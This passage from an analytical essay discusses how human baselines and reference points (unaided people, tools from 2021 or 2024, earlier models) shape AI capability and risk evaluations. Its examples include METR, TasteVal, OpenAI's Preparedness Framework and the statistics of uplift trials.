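A university could reply that it still needs to know how good a student's unaided English is. Students have to follow seminars and answer questions in conversation, and someone whose English is too weak to notice errors in an AI summary can't safely rely on it. The move towards supervised and oral exams strengthens this reply, since a student who copes well with an assistant all year may have to pass without it. Gui accepts that unaided proficiency still matters and wants to keep testing it. Gui proposes labelling that score as unaided proficiency and gathering separate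 evidence where a university wants to know about AI-assisted work.

Gui also raises a fairness problem with adding AI to these tests. Universities usually require them only of applicants from non-English-speaking backgrounds. If the tests covered skills such as prompting and checking sources, those applicants would have to demonstrate these skills, while native speakers, who may need them just as much, could be admitted without doing so.

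## Choosing the reference point: unaided people and earlier tools

A university that labels an English score as unaided tells readers how the test was taken. Comparisons between AI systems and humans often leave out such details. A developer may call a model better than a human expert, or no more dangerous than existing tools, without saying whether the expert had an AI assistant or which tools count as existing. These details can reverse the conclusion, because many experts now work with AI and the freely available tools change every few months.

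### Gaps in human baselines

People often call AI models superhuman because of comparisons with human baselines. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and concluded that existing methods are "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images and similar material. Forty-nine of the benchmark reports had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for the people and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Someone with ten seconds and a small picture will miss details that they would catch with ten minutes and a large one, so readers of the other reports can't tell how strong the human baseline was.

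The audit checked each report for 14 details, which didn't include whether participants could use AI. This hardly matters for a baseline from 2021, because participants had no capable assistant to consult. It matters more for a baseline from 2026, because the score could reflect the AI's performance rather than the participants' own.

STREAM (McCaslin et al.), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state any differences between the test the AI took and the test people took. If there is no human baseline, it asks them to explain why, offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements, and justify why that comparison is informative about risk. Earlier models are convenient because testers can often rerun them under the new conditions. But a model that scores slightly higher than its predecessor may still perform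 far better or far worse than a person.

### Rules that keep AI out of the baseline

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. For HCAST, a collection of software tasks, METR lets the people who set these times search the internet and use most of their normal programming tools, including tools that check code for mistakes. They may not use Copilot, ChatGPT or any other AI tool, online services that require an account, or any tool that solves the task for them.

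The instructions count ChatGPT as an AI tool but not Google, which leaves the same loophole for AI-written search answers as in uplift trials.

METR's ban on AI assistance makes sense because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take people up to eight hours without AI. If METR let people use an assistant that made them four times as fast, the same tasks would take two hours, and the model would get a two-hour rating. A year later, a better model might complete tasks that take people 16 hours without AI, but a better assistant might also make people eight times as fast. The new model would still get a two-hour rating, although it could do tasks twice as long as the old one could.

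Task lengths based on how long unaided people take are easy to misread, however. If a model completes an "eight-hour task" at a company where everyone uses AI, it may save only two hours of someone's time.

Bans also depend on participants obeying them, which 35 per cent failed to do in the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment. Rates will differ between recruitment platforms and tasks, but even a moderate rate can spoil a baseline. Suppose people would score 50 per cent on a test unaided, the AI alone scores 90, and 35 per cent of participants secretly paste in the questions. The measured human baseline will be

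0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 90 = 64 per cent

A new model that scores 60 would then seem worse than people, even though people working alone score 50. Secret AI use in the control group of an uplift trial also makes AI look less capable than it is, so the two errors don't cancel out when a developer relies on both kinds of evidence. In unsupervised online tests, the researcher may also have to check that a person took part at all, since commercial browser agents can already complete a survey.

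### Twenty-four experts with an AI coder

Some baselines mix aided and unaided work on purpose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, using eight AI research tasks in areas such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The researchers compared how much computing a model and the best expert needed to reach the same result. On this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

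The 24 experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they directed the same coding agent as the models did. They could also ask another AI how the agent's work was going, and all of them did, with a median of 28 questions per attempt. The human baseline therefore includes AI help with coding but not with judgement. Since the models had the same coding help, a difference in results should mostly reflect the choice of experiments, which is what Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure.

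The experts did have to learn how to instruct an AI. A monitoring program rejected descriptions that were too vague to carry out. The best human attempts had about 5.6 rejections each, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69 per cent lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, so the rejections probably didn't hurt the experts' results much. But they suggest that those results partly depended on the skill at working with AI that Riedl and Weidmann found to be separate from unaided ability.

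The study doesn't test experts working with a model. A laboratory deciding whether to let a model design its experiments needs that comparison, because its researchers could consult the model. An expert advised by Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An expert could add that check, though in many other experiments people using an AI have done no better than the AI alone.

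The baseline also depends on how many experts took part. It is the best expert attempt on each task, out of an average of three, while each model's score is an average over six attempts. If a model and the experts were equally good, a single attempt by the model would beat the best of three experts only one time in four. This makes the result for Opus 5.5 more impressive. But with ten experts per task, the baseline would probably have been higher and the lead smaller, even with the same model and equally skilled experts.

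The two sides also spent different amounts. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human, whose cost was mostly salary. At equal cost, the model could make about 32 attempts for each human one.

### The dates in OpenAI's thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses different reference points for different risks. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT was released the following year, so the comparison is with people who have no capable AI assistant.

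For AI research, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. They could already use AI to write code by then, so this baseline includes some AI help. One way to reach the higher "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

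The 2024 reference point is easier to use than the 2021 one. A company can look up in its records how long it took to get from one model to the next in 2024, and that figure won't change. Researchers have no comparable control group from 2021 to look up, because the first well-known uplift trials in biology appeared in early 2024. They have to imitate one with today's people and websites.

The cybersecurity levels don't include a date. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so the threshold depends on what attackers can do at the time. Critical describes something the model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. This threshold may also shift, because a system that counts as well protected today may not in two years if defenders also use AI.

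OpenAI still seems to use the 2021 comparison. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to rate its new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. No replacement appears to have come out since.

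The control groups in Anthropic's biology trials can use only the internet, but this baseline isn't tied to a fixed date. As AI spreads across the web, such groups get more help from it each year, so the measured uplift of a new model will shrink unless researchers block that help.

### Four small steps

Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and four successive models each add five percentage points.

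| | Success rate | Gain over the previous step | Ratio to the previous step | Gain since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | | | |
| First model | 15% | 5 points | 1.50 | 5 points |
| Second model | 20% | 5 points | 1.33 | 10 points |
| Third model | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 | 15 points |
| Fourth model | 30% | 5 points | 1.20 | 20 points |

By the fourth model, the success rate has tripled, so 1,000 attempts would produce 300 successes instead of 100. But all four models will pass if a regulator restricts only those that add at least ten points to what people could already do with earlier tools. The ratio of each model's success rate to the previous one is even more reassuring, because it falls with each release. If the regulator instead compares each model with people without AI, the second model already reaches the limit.

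Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 690 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first step, and about 1,250 for the last. Detecting the whole rise from 10 to 30 per cent would take only about 62 per group. If researchers ran a separate trial for each of the four releases with 55 people per group, about the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed, there would be nearly a two-in-three chance that none of the trials would find a significant effect. A single trial of that size comparing the fourth model with no AI would have about a 77 per cent chance of finding one.

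A developer could answer that a release decision should depend only on what that release adds. If the first three models remain available, blocking the fourth will keep the success rate at 25 per cent, not return it to 10. Counting all 20 points against the fourth developer would hold it responsible for other companies' models, and would delay any benefits of the new model to reduce risk by only five points.

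This is a good argument when the earlier models are out of everyone's control, for example because their developers published the weights. It is much weaker if one company made all four models and controls access to them. That company can also add safeguards to the older models, so it is choosing between 30 per cent and something closer to 10. If four companies made one model each, every company can truthfully say that it added only five points. No company can remove the other 15 points by itself, but a regulator with authority over all four could.

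### The case for each reference point

A fixed reference point lets researchers track the total increase in what people can do with AI. It also prevents a model's rating from falling because competitors have been careless. Suppose a model raises people's scores by 15 points over what they can achieve with the tools available in March. In September, another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. If researchers repeat the comparison using the tools then available, they will measure no uplift from the first model, even though it hasn't changed and the world has become more dangerous.

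But a fixed reference point gets harder to reproduce, because both the internet and people have changed since 2021. Biology students recruited today may have spent years learning with a chatbot. If this made them better at biology, the control group will do better than a 2021 group would have, and the trial will understate what AI has added since then. If it weakened their skills, the trial will overstate AI's contribution. Real-world defences may have changed too. If suppliers now check orders more carefully than they did in 2021, a comparison of tools alone will exaggerate the rise in risk.

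A fixed threshold also stops distinguishing between models once one has crossed it, because every stronger model will normally cross it too. The developer then needs a higher threshold or a comparison with the previous model to tell whether the latest one is more worrying.

A moving reference point is closer to the choice a developer faces at release, and researchers can measure it with tools participants already have. But Paskov and colleagues list shifting baselines among the reasons an uplift result may not apply later. They say that older fields have also had trouble choosing a control group, but that the usual remedies aren't good enough for studies of AI. One solution they collected from practitioners is for the field to agree on conventions for baselines and controls, so that results from different trials at least share a reference point.

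OpenAI in effect uses both kinds of reference point. It measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

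It makes sense to measure the total from a fixed date and then decide with the present situation in mind, because the public can see the total even when the decision rests on the latest step. The last condition is a weak limit by itself, because it takes very little to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, where the problem of small steps returns if each company judges only its own contribution.

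### Reusing old measurements

Researchers who can't recreate a past baseline may be able to reuse data collected at the time. This is safest when the task, instructions, marking and kind of participant have stayed the same. Anthropic's comparison of biologists using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shows how changed conditions can make a newer model look less helpful.

TasteVal includes an experiment that changed a condition for the models but not for the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, to imitate research where nobody knows exactly how to measure success. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the expert baseline fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores and might have got worse by just as much without them, so the drop doesn't show that experts are better at such research. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat the lower figure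 as a minimum for how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

Another approach is to link measurements in a chain. TasteVal has three fixed references: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0. It compares each model with the reference closest to it in time, then converts the result into a comparison with the experts. The conversion rates come from models that two neighbouring references can both measure. Suppose one such model is half as efficient as the experts and five times as efficient as GPT-4. The experts are then ten times as efficient as GPT-4, so a model that only matches GPT-4 scores 0.1. Old scores stay the same when new models arrive. The conversion rates varied up to ninefold between tasks, so TasteVal calculated them separately for each task.

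Uplift trials could do something similar by giving one group the previous model and another the new one, then adding up the gains, but the errors would add up too. Suppose the four trials, with 55 people per group, each measured a gain of five points. The total gain would be 20 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −10 to 50. A single trial of that size that compared the fourth model with no AI and found the same 20-point gain would have an interval of about 5 to 35. Occasional direct comparisons with a group that has no AI are therefore worth running, even if researchers can't run one for every release.

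A chain also needs the old models to remain available. TasteVal also depends on Opus 4.8, which did the coding for everyone. If Anthropic withdraws it, testers will have to use a different coding agent for new models, and they won't know how well the 24 experts would have done with that agent.

### Matching the comparison to the question

An unaided baseline suits some questions and misleads on others.

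| Question | Comparison | Is an unaided baseline right? | Can researchers still measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace this worker? | AI alone against the worker with their usual tools | Only if the worker has no AI | Yes |
| Will a new assistant help this worker? | The worker with it against the worker with their usual tools | Only if the worker has no AI | Yes |
| How much risk has AI added in total? | People with AI against people from before AI | Yes | Only roughly, with restricted equipment or old data |
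| How much risk does one release add? | People with the new model against people with the best existing ones | No | Yes, but small effects need very large trials |
| How would people cope if AI failed? | Today's people with AI switched off | Yes | Yes, in short tests |

Suppose a worker scores 60 unaided and 90 with an AI assistant, and the AI alone scores 80. An employer who compares 80 with 60 will conclude that the AI is better and replace the worker, which lowers the quality of the work from 90 to 80. This might still pay if the AI is much cheaper, but the employer should know about the loss. The right baseline is the worker's score with the assistant, which is also easier to measure because the worker doesn't have to give up the assistant for the test.

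The same is true of a new assistant for someone who already has one. The employer needs an unaided group only to find out how much AI has helped altogether, and many programmers no longer agree to be in one. Records from before the company adopted AI can partly replace that group if the company still does the same kind of work.

To measure the risk added by one release, testers should give the comparison group the best models an attacker could already get, not only the developer's previous one. If novices already score 25 per cent with a rival's free model, a new model that also gets them to 25 per cent adds nothing for most attackers, however much better it is than its predecessor.

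Measuring total risk requires a comparison with unaided people who never had AI, while estimating what would happen in an AI outage requires testing people who have worked with AI for years and then lose it. Today's control groups increasingly resemble the second group, and researchers who use them to represent the first should say so.

An old control group can serve as the baseline for total risk, but for an outage it can only help to show whether people have got worse, which was its role in the Polish colonoscopy study.
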